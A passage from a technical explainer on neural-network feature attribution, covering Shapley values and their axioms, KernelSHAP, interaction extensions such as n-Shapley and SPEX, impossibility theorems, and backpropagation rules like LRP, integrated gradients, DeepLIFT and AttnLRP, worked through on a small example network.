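Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that, for a given value function, only Shapley values have all three properties. It builds on a 1985 game theory result by Young, who also required symmetry, meaning that two parts that always add the same amount get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee drop symmetry as redundant, but the example network suggests that it is necessary. A method that always switches the parts on in the order 1, 2, 3 gives them attributions of 2, 5 and −1. These sum to 6, absent parts get nothing, and no part's attribution can fall while its contributions stay the same or rise. This method therefore has all three properties, and only the symmetry requirement excludes it.

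An older list of axioms leads to the same values. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list the axioms as symmetry, a dummy axiom (a part that never changes the output gets zero) and additivity (if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs). Without additivity, the parts of the example network could share the rise of 6 equally, with 2 each. That division is complete, treats equal parts equally and gives nothing to idle parts. Kumar and colleagues point out that game theorists defend additivity mainly as a mathematical convenience, since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for the players.

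### The same values from a weighted fit

Shapley values also solve a fitting problem like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee looked for the weights on masks that would make a linear fit return them, and found

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of parts present and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks with that many parts. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the fit to match the network exactly on both. With 20 parts, a mask that keeps one part or 19 parts has a weight of 0.05, and a mask that keeps ten has a weight of about one in a million. LIME's weights are high only near the full input, whereas these are high at both ends.

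KernelSHAP, the method built on this formula, runs the network on a sample of masks and estimates all the attributions in one regression. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches a given accuracy with fewer runs of the network than estimating each attribution separately.

With three parts, the six masks between the ends all have the same weight, and the fit is

g(z) = 1 + 4z₁ + 3z₂ − z₃

The Shapley sum is exact on the four masks where parts 1 and 2 are both present or both absent, and 2 too high on the other four, so its mean squared error over the eight masks is 2. LIME's widest kernel gave the same weights but a constant of 0, and its error was 1. Requiring the sum to match the network's output exactly when all parts are absent and when all are present therefore reduces the share of the network's variation that it captures from 87% to 73%.

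Shapley values and an equally weighted fit give the same attributions here only because the interaction has two parts. If a bonus needs three parts, Shapley values give each part a third of it. An equally weighted fit gives each part a quarter, so the attributions add up to only three quarters of the bonus. Game theorists call the equally weighted version the Banzhaf value.

### What absence does to the numbers

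The attributions so far use a reference of zero. If absence instead means averaging over equally likely masks, the baseline rises to 3, and the same formula gives attributions of 2.5, 2 and −0.5. The lower two rows of the next table use the data from the first section, where part 2 always equals part 1 and part 3 is a separate coin flip.

| Meaning of absence | Baseline | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Total |
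|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| Average over equally likely masks | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 7 |
| Marginal rule, parts 1 and 2 identical | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 7 |
| Conditional rule, parts 1 and 2 identical | 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 7 |

The four rows explain different things about the same output of the same network, and the uniqueness theorem applies to each row separately. The top row explains why the output is 7 instead of 1, and the second explains why it is 7 instead of 3. In the last row, parts 1 and 2 get equal credit, although the network gives them different weights, because seeing one of them reveals the other.

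Kumar and colleagues add that the conditional rule makes attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose two independent features, A and B, each leave the average prediction unchanged when known alone, but raise it by 6 when both are known. Each gets 3. If the analyst also lists C, an exact copy of B, then A comes after B or C in four of the six possible orders and is credited with the full 6 in each, so A gets 4, while B and C get 1 each. Listing C raises A's share from 3 to 4 and reduces the share of B and its copy from 3 to 2, although the model's predictions haven't changed. If B is a protected characteristic and C a stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could disagree only because one lists C.

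One proposed repair averages only over feature orders that fit known causal relationships, for example by always adding a cause before its effects. A copy of a feature, added after the original, then gets no credit. This gives up symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst has.

### How an interaction is divided

In the top row of the table, part 1's attribution of 4 is its own effect of 2 plus half of the bonus. Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, give a short proof that Shapley values always divide interactions this way. Write the value function as a sum of terms, each of which appears only when all its members are present. By additivity, it is enough to divide one term at a time. A part outside the term never changes it and gets nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and these amounts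 have to sum to the term. With k members, each gets 1/k of it:

φᵢ = (effect of i) + ½ (pairs that include i) + ⅓ (triples that include i) + …

The rule also explains the second row of the table. Averaged over masks, the network has effects of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 at 111 and an interaction of 1, which the rule splits equally between parts 1 and 2.

The attributions are the same whether the interaction is written as a bonus or a penalty. In the OR version of the network, parts 1 and 2 have effects of 6 and 5 and share a penalty of 4. Subtracting half the penalty from each effect again gives attributions of 4 and 3.

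A list of Shapley values therefore cannot show whether a network has interactions. With a reference of zero, the additive network 1 + 4z₁ + 3z₂ − z₃ has the same attributions as the example network. An attribution of zero also does not mean that a part never affects the output. In z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ at 111, the attribution of part 1 is the sum of half of 1 and half of −1, which is zero, but part 1 would affect the output if only part 2 or only part 3 were removed.

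*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) extends the method to give interactions their own terms. Its n-Shapley values assign a number to every set of up to n parts. At order 1, they are the ordinary Shapley values. Order 2 adds a term for each pair, which measures how much more the two parts add together than separately, averaged over what else is present. Half of that term is subtracted from each part's own value. In the example network with a reference of zero, the pair of parts 1 and 2 gets 4, and the single attributions change from 4, 3 and −1 to 2, 1 and −1. These terms match the network's own formula, so order 2 is exact here. At order M, n-Shapley values reproduce any function exactly, with up to 2ᴹ terms.

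In general, order n is enough if the model has no interactions with more than n members and the value function uses either the marginal rule or, when features are independent, the conditional rule. Two other extensions of Shapley values, the Shapley Taylor index and Faith-Shap, then give the same terms. As a check, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on American census data about travel and ran KernelSHAP on it. When they plotted a feature's attributions against its values, the points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

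The extension can also be used to measure how much interaction a model contains. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, on four datasets. The additive models did fairly well, but a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model, so a model can contain a lot of interaction that doesn't improve its accuracy.

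High-order interactions are hard to estimate when v is itself an average over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken too many samples. With too few samples, the estimates contained lower-order effects that the functions do not have.

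### Two meanings of "local"

Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that Shapley values do not approximate a function locally. Han and colleagues had earlier listed KernelSHAP among eight methods that do. Both groups agree on how the values are calculated but disagree about what "local" means.

For Bordt and von Luxburg, a local method depends on how the function behaves near the input being explained. Shapley values need not depend on this behavior. Adding the term 10z₁(1 − z₁) to the example network leaves all eight outputs unchanged, because the term is zero when z₁ is 0 or 1. The attributions under a reference of zero therefore remain 4, 3 and −1. But the slope for part 1 at the input 111 changes from 6 to −4, so a small increase in z₁ now lowers the output even though the attribution for part 1 is still 4.

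Han and colleagues define a neighbourhood as any distribution of altered inputs made from the original one. KernelSHAP's altered inputs are masked copies of the original, so it meets this definition, even though it weights masks that remove almost every feature as heavily as masks that remove almost none. "Local" in this sense means only that the explanation is for one input, whereas most readers would expect a local explanation to describe how the model behaves close to that input.

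### The cost of exact values

The formula uses the network's output on every mask, and each additional part doubles the number of masks. There are about a million masks for 20 parts and about a billion for 30. If v is an average over data, computing it for each mask takes many runs of the network.

The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. This average is correct in expectation, but a single estimate can differ noticeably from the exact value. In the example network, a random order credits part 1 with either 2 or 6, so the typical error is 0.4 with 25 orders and 0.2 with 100. Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, compared a standard sampling program with exact values for formulas that contain interactions of two and four features. With 25 samples, some of the program's attributions were far from the exact values.

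Hu and Wang also show how to avoid sampling when each interaction involves only a few parts. If no interaction has more than two members, a part's Shapley value is the average of two contributions. To compute them, split the other parts into any two groups and measure what the part adds to each group. In the example network, part 1 contributes 2 when nothing else is present and 6 when everything else is, so its Shapley value is 4. This takes four evaluations of v per part, however many parts there are. For interactions of up to four members, the number of evaluations per part grows in proportion to the number of parts, and for interactions of up to six, it grows with the square of that number. The maximum interaction size is sometimes known in advance. For example, a boosted-tree model whose trees are at most four splits deep cannot contain an interaction of more than four features. When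 the maximum is not known, Hu and Wang raise the assumed limit until the attributions stop changing.

Gevaert and Saeys train a surrogate model once and reuse it for many explanations. The surrogate has terms for single features and small groups of features, and they obtain attributions by dividing each term equally among its features. On German credit data, producing 1,000 explanations with KernelSHAP took about 90 times as long as training and using a surrogate with pair terms. On a dataset with 82 features, and so 3,321 pairs to fit, the surrogate took longer than one of the sampling methods. On most of their five datasets, pair terms were enough for an R² of about 0.9 or more against sampled Shapley values.

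Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some classes of model. TreeSHAP computes them for decision trees in polynomial time. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) does the same for models that compare an input with each training example by multiplying one similarity score per feature. Trying every mask handled about 20 features in 20 seconds, while the paper's method handled 1,000 features. The method removes a feature by setting its similarity score to 1. For the most common kernel, this treats the input as exactly matching every training example on that feature. The values are exact for this definition of a missing feature, but few users would have chosen it, and the baseline is a sum of model coefficients instead of an average prediction.

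### Searching for a few strong interactions

Language models have far more parts than these methods can handle, and their predictions often depend on combinations of parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, although neither word is positive without the other. Earlier interaction methods list every possible combination up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 parts. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those.

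The search represents the model's output as a sum of parity terms. Each term belongs to a set of parts, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of those parts is present. For the example network, the constant is 3, the terms for parts 1, 2 and 3 have sizes 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the term for parts 1 and 2 has size 1, and the other three are zero. These sizes match those in the decomposition averaged over masks. Estimating terms like 4z₁z₂ amplifies noise in the model's outputs, so Kang and colleagues prefer parity terms.

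SPEX chooses its masks so that it can find large terms without testing each one:

1. It runs the model on a batch of 256 masks with a pattern that sorts all the terms into 256 buckets. Only the total in each bucket is visible, but if few terms are large, most buckets contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the batch with certain parts flipped in every mask. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the flipped parts, so the signs over several repeats reveal which parts the large term contains.
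3. It picks the flips with an error-correcting code, like those that protect data on a noisy line, so that a few wrong signs do not spoil the result.
4. It does all this for three different random patterns and combines their estimates.

Explaining one output takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n model runs for n parts. The factor of 5 sets how many errors the code can correct and roughly limits the size of the interactions. For 1,000 parts, the total is about 38,000 runs, which is a lot for a large model but far fewer than the roughly 8 trillion possible five-member interactions.

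Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and on questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. They used a small classifier for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions, where the value function measured how strongly the model still predicted its original answer after some words or sentences were removed. They measured fidelity as R² on 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX beat methods that assign one number to each part of the input by up to 20%. On short reviews, an older index with high-order interactions came close to SPEX, but the computation it required grew quickly with length.

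A random mask removes about half the parts, so this R² mostly measures agreement on heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues therefore also removed the parts that each method ranked as most influential and measured how much the output changed. On inputs of 32 to 63 parts, SPEX did best on both sets of questions, and on the reviews it did about as well as methods with pair terms.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs by using another regularity, which is that when a large interaction matters, smaller interactions among its members usually matter too. Boosted trees capture such nested patterns easily, so the method fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. The paper reports that this takes about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and gives 20% higher fidelity than methods that assign one number to each part. It also applies the method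 with attention heads, which are components inside the model, as the parts.

### Objections to the values themselves

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values suit additive models but reveal little about others, a problem that faster calculation doesn't fix. Their example is a product of independent features that each average zero. Knowing any incomplete set of features leaves the expected product at zero, so all the features get equal shares. With two features at the input (10, 0.1), the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. Equal shares are defensible, because neither feature alone changes the expected product, but they don't show which change to the input would move the output most.

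They also show that a positive attribution can mislead someone who wants to increase the output. Take the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average is 0 and its value at x = 1 is 2, so x gets an attribution of 2. Someone with x = 1 who wants a higher score might raise x further, but the function is already at its peak, so any change lowers the score. The attribution correctly compares this person's score with the average, but it doesn't describe the effect of changing x.

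Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents, yet relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Another experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

Exact Shapley values can also conflict with a logical definition of feature relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It gives functions whose exact Shapley values are zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

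Whether a feature is relevant depends on the definition used. The function "x₁ or x₂" is 1 at the input (1, 0). Under the logical definition, which considers only what guarantees the result, x₂ is irrelevant because x₁ = 1 is enough. If both features are fair coin flips, the baseline is 0.75 and the Shapley values are 0.375 for x₁ and −0.125 for x₂. The value for x₂ is negative because, when x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ is 0 lowers the chance of a 1 from 75% to 50%. Shapley values average over such states of partial knowledge. This makes them unsuitable for readers who want guarantees, but the proofs do not show that they are wrong for readers who want a comparison with the average.

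### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about changes near the input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of repayment. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

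The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a range around its current value, and that the baseline puts some weight within that range but outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A reference of zero usually does this, and so does a set of training data with at least one point there. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

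Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input. With one feature, the attribution must equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f further away can give that average whatever value is needed without affecting the function near x. The modified example network shows the opposite case, where the attribution stays at 4 while the slope goes from 6 to −4. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses only the attributions to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. The test's rate of correct answers for one kind plus its rate for the other cannot exceed 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

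These rates are for the worst model in each class, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. For the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tested whether attributions could predict which way the output changed and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

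The theorem does not apply to linear models, where all these methods identify the effect of a change. It does apply to very small changes, for which the gradient is reliable but SHAP and integrated gradients are not, because they still depend on how the model behaves at a distant baseline. The theorem assumes continuous features, or discrete ones with more than a few values, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent. Such features still have a milder version of the problem. For example, attributions of 4, 3 and −1 fit both the example network, where removing part 1 lowers the output by 6, and an additive network, where removing it lowers the output by 4.

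An attribution compares the input with a baseline and was never meant to predict the effects of small changes, but people do use attributions this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Bordt and von Luxburg's results support a narrower defence of Shapley values. If a model is additive, each feature's Shapley values under the marginal rule lie on that feature's curve, so attributions for many inputs show whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The impossibility theorem concerns the attributions for a single input. But a user has to know that the model is additive, or nearly so, before reading a curve this way. Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley values suit every function.

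Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether it reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, for example, one would change the watermark many times and look at the outputs. If a model's output can change no faster than its input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting, in five runs, a 1% change in the output caused by a 5% change in one pixel. For ten pixels that may act jointly, they estimate about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

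## Passing the output back through the layers

LIME and Shapley values need many runs of the network on altered inputs. Anyone who has the weights can instead work back from the output to the inputs, often in two or three passes through the network.

### The linear piece around an input

For a fixed pattern of neurons that are on and off, every ReLU is a multiplication by 1 or 0, and the network is a stack of linear layers. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, multiply these layers together to get one linear function. With two hidden layers it is

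f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + b̂

The W's are the weight matrices. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and b̂ is the total contribution of the biases. For a classifier, this formula gives the logits.

At 111 the hidden unit of the example network is on, so z₁ + z₂ − 1 can replace the ReLU. The network becomes

1 + 2z₁ + z₂ − z₃ + 4(z₁ + z₂ − 1) = −3 + 6z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃

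Where the unit is off, the formula is 1 + 2z₁ + z₂ − z₃. Between them, the two formulas describe the whole network.

Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Each side is where one neuron switches on or off, and in the example network the only boundary is z₁ + z₂ = 1. A full explanation of a prediction therefore needs both the linear formula and the inequalities that define the input's region.

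A network with N hidden ReLU neurons could have up to 2ᴺ patterns, but small trained networks use far fewer. One with 22 hidden neurons, trained on 20,000 points in a plane, had 266 of a possible 4.2 million. Two networks with ten hidden neurons each, trained to tell apart pictures of clothing, had 78 and 23 of a possible 1,024. In a large network, every available input may have its own pattern. Chu and colleagues treat this as the worst case for computing time, but it is also the worst case for a reader, who would need a separate formula for each prediction.

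The formula is exact only inside its region. LIME fits the same formula when its kernel is very narrow, and that formula was wrong for the two masks well past the boundary.

### Four rules on one network

**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the gradient, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the input 111, it gives 6, 5 and −1. These sum to 10, and adding the linear formula's constant of −3 gives the output of 7.

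**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference x̄ to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The hidden unit switches on halfway along the line from 000 to 111. Part 1's gradient is 2 before that point and 6 after it, which averages 4. Part 2's gradient is 1 and then 5, which averages 3, and part 3's average is −1. The sum is 6, as completeness requires. Software approximates the integral by computing gradients at many points on the line, so this method takes more computation than the other three.

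**DeepLIFT's rescale rule** compares each neuron at the input with the same neuron at the reference. It replaces the slope of the activation function with a ratio:

m = (change in the neuron's output) / (change in the neuron's sum)

The hidden unit's sum rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so m is ½. Part 1 gets 2 directly and 1 × ½ × 4 = 2 through the hidden unit, or 4 in total. Part 2 gets 3 and part 3 gets −1. With one hidden layer, m equals the average slope along the straight line from reference to input, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients always agree. In deeper networks they can differ, although Sarpong and Commey note that they converge when the steps from reference to input are small.

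**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, starts with the whole output as "relevance" and divides it in proportion to what each input added to a neuron's sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (sⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

Here sⱼ is the sum of neuron j, Rⱼ is its relevance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The output of 7 is the sum of 2, 1 and −1 from the three parts, 4 from the hidden unit and 1 from the bias, and each receives relevance equal to its contribution. The hidden unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1, so its relevance of 4 is divided into 4 for part 1, 4 for part 2 and −4 for its bias. The total relevance is 6 for part 1, 5 for part 2, −1 for part 3 and −3 for the two biases together.

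Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that conservation holds here only if each bias counts as an extra neuron with no connection to the input. The alternative is to divide a bias's share equally among the neuron's inputs. For the hidden unit, this subtracts 2 from each of parts 1 and 2 and gives 4, 3 and −1, with the output's bias of 1 as the baseline.

All the disagreement comes from the hidden unit's bias. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that gradient times input, this LRP rule and DeepLIFT's rescale rule are equivalent in ReLU networks without biases if the reference is zero. Integrated gradients also matches them, because shrinking the input towards zero in such a network never switches a neuron on or off.

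The match between 4, 3, −1 and the Shapley values is partly luck, since the hidden unit gives parts 1 and 2 equal weights. Suppose a second network has 4 ReLU(2z₁ + z₂ − 2) in place of 4 ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1). It has the same output as the example network on all eight masks, but the rules now disagree:

| Method, at 111 | Example network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from zero | 4, 3, −1 | 4, 3, −1 |
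| Integrated gradients from zero | 4, 3, −1 | 4.67, 2.33, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 4, 3, −1 | 4.67, 2.33, −1 |
| LRP, hidden bias divided equally | 4, 3, −1 | 6, 1, −1 |
| LRP, biases keep their share | 6, 5, −1 | 10, 5, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 6, 5, −1 | 10, 5, −1 |

The first four rows satisfy completeness in both columns, yet part 2 gets 3, 2.33 or 1 in the second network, depending on the method. Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs for the eight masks, while the other methods also depend on what the network does between those masks or on how it computes the result.

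### The Taylor argument for the rules

The usual argument for the way LRP divides relevance is deep Taylor decomposition. It replaces each neuron, or each larger operation, with a linear approximation around a reference point x̃:

fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Jⱼᵢ(x̃) xᵢ + b̃ⱼ

Jⱼᵢ is the gradient of operation j with respect to its input i at the reference point. The remainder b̃ⱼ contains the constant and the approximation error. The method assumes that the operation's relevance is a fixed multiple of its output, so each term's share of the relevance equals its share of the output. For a linear layer, the gradient is the weight matrix at any reference point, and the result is the LRP rule above.

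For non-linear operations, the result depends on the reference point. When the example network's hidden unit is expanded around 111, parts 1 and 2 each get 4 through it and the remainder is −4. When it is expanded around 000, where the unit is off, the gradient is zero, so parts 1 and 2 get nothing through it and the remainder is 4. Both are valid Taylor expansions, so the argument justifies a rule only as far as it justifies the reference point. The argument also treats the ratio of relevance to output as constant, although in general that ratio changes with the input too.

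### Running totals for groups of features

The rules so far score single features. Contextual decomposition scores a group of features, such as a phrase, by carrying two totals forward through the network, β for the group's contribution and γ for everything else's. At every neuron, β + γ equals the neuron's actual value. Linear layers act on each total separately, so only the biases and the outputs of activation functions need a rule for how to split them. A common version for ReLU networks divides each bias in proportion to the sizes of the two totals. It then assigns ReLU(β) to the group and the remainder, ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β), to everything else.

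When the group is only part 1 of the example network, the hidden unit receives 1 from the group and 1 from the rest. Splitting the bias of −1 equally between them leaves 0.5 each, so part 1's score is 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, ignoring the output's bias. The score for parts 1 and 2 together is 7, which includes the whole bonus.

Grouping words matters more when one cancels another. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(good − not), where each word is 1 if present. For "not good", its output is 0. The word "good" gets a score of 1, while "not" and the whole phrase each get 0. The difference of −1 between the phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores is the effect of the negation. One limitation is that scores from separate runs need not sum to the output, although the scores of the group and the rest do within each run. Here, the rest gets −1 when "good" is the group and 0 when "not" is the group.

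*Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019) developed the method for LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. It tested the method on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in which people also rated the phrases. Those ratings supplied examples of negations that turn a phrase positive or negative, and the method extracted both kinds from the LSTM. This is a better test than checking whether a heat map looks plausible, but it assumes that the network handles negation roughly as people do.

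A sentence has too many possible groups of words to inspect by hand. The hierarchical extension, agglomerative contextual decomposition, therefore builds a tree of groups, starting with small ones and using the group scores to decide which to join. In Murdoch's example, a network rates "not very good" as negative, and the tree can show the step at which the score changes sign. The extension also works on image networks. In experiments, the trees helped people pick the more accurate of two networks and trust the networks' outputs more, although more trust is only a benefit if the outputs are reliable.

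*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* also reports that the trees change little under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to fool the network. This is presented as a sign that the method captures fundamental aspects of the input and ignores noise. But a successful attack changes the prediction, so an explanation that barely changes may miss the cause.

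### What attention and normalization break

In a transformer, each word gathers information from other words through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every word. It compares queries with keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV

The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Because of softmax and normalization, a transformer is not piecewise linear, even if its neurons are ReLUs. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention and LayerNorm, a common normalization step, as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers.

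LayerNorm rescales a word's internal numbers to a standard spread, so doubling all of them barely changes the output. As a result, the contributions from gradient times input nearly cancel, and nearly all the relevance ends up in the remainder. Attention multiplies the attention weights A by the values V, both of which depend on the input, and the LRP rule for weighted sums doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the two factors.

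Ali and colleagues avoid both problems with CP-LRP, which passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged and treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. The method explains what a word contributed once the model attended to it, but not why the model attended to it. The hypergraph model described earlier has the same limitation because its neighbour weights are frozen.

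AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It gives each factor of a product half, which is also the Shapley division from zero. For softmax it uses a Taylor expansion at the actual scores:

Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − aᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Here xᵢ is a score, aᵢ is the resulting attention weight, and R′ᵢ is the relevance that arrives at that weight. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The first score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second receives nothing, and the remainder absorbs 0.76.

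This breaks strict conservation, which Ali and colleagues wanted to keep. Achtibat and colleagues reply that softmax gives equal, nonzero weights when all the scores are zero, so some of its output is a constant that no input should get credit for. For LayerNorm they expand around zero and get Ali and colleagues' rule, which passes relevance through unchanged. They give reasons for each choice, but because they use a different reference point for each operation, the Taylor argument is closer to a description of rules that work than to a derivation of them.

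### Measured fidelity and cost

Achtibat and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing words or image patches in order of relevance. If the attributions are good, replacing the most relevant ones first should lower the model's confidence quickly, while replacing the least relevant ones first should lower it slowly. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, so higher is better, and random attributions score about 0.

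| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word on Wikipedia | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | −0.06 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 1.74 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
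| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 1.76 |

AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, but the new attention rules are not always the reason. On photographs it uses the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions in linear layers. Adding that rule to CP-LRP raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the attention rules add only 0.13 more. On the questions, the difference from CP-LRP is well within the margin of error. The clearest gains are on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

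The main practical advantage of passing the output back through the layers is that it takes less computation. The memory-saving version of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the text's length. Removing words one at a time needs a forward pass for every word, but uses less memory.

The backward pass also gives a score to every neuron it passes through. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron for cold places in a small language model. After they switched that neuron off and amplified one for sweets, the model completed "Ice bears live in the" with a candy store instead of the Arctic.

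### Repairs since 2024

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encodings, the numbers that represent each word's position. In models that add these numbers to the input, some relevance flows to the encodings, so a map of only the words' relevance doesn't sum to the output. Their method propagates relevance to the positions separately and adds it to the map.

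Other work tries to extend the rules to more kinds of network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP software for transformers applied its rules only inside attention and skipped the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic operations, such as multiplying two arrays, instead of for whole layers. These rules covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, without model-specific code. That figure measures the software's coverage and doesn't test the attributions.

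*HiLRP* (2026) reports that earlier rules fail on some image transformers, either by stopping at a layer they do not support or by losing relevance without warning because a normalization step drives it to zero. In tests of 14 methods on 10 architectures, no earlier method was reliable on every family of image transformer. Faithfulness correlation, a popular fidelity measure, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it was defined, so rankings based on it mean little.

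LRP did better in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which compared attribution methods on models trained on the gene activity of individual cells. LRP had the highest fidelity on every architecture tested. The test masked genes according to rankings from a separate set of cells, so a method could not score well by fitting the quirks of the test cells.

### Conserved totals with unstable shares

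A method can conserve total relevance at every step and still divide it arbitrarily. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4 and each multiplication splits relevance in half, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Both sets sum to 24, but the first and last factors swap shares even though the function is the same. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each factor 8, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24.

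Attention without softmax has the same ambiguity, because (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. You et al. built two networks for handwritten digits that shared all their weights and differed only in which multiplication came first. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gave identical attributions. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered this way. The experiment shows that AttnLRP's rule is sensitive to how a network computes its output, but it doesn't show how much this matters in practice.

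They also compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit drops when one word is masked. This is the same test as occlusion. They used BERT, an older language model, on short review sentences and full film reviews. The deletion score in the table is again the gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first.

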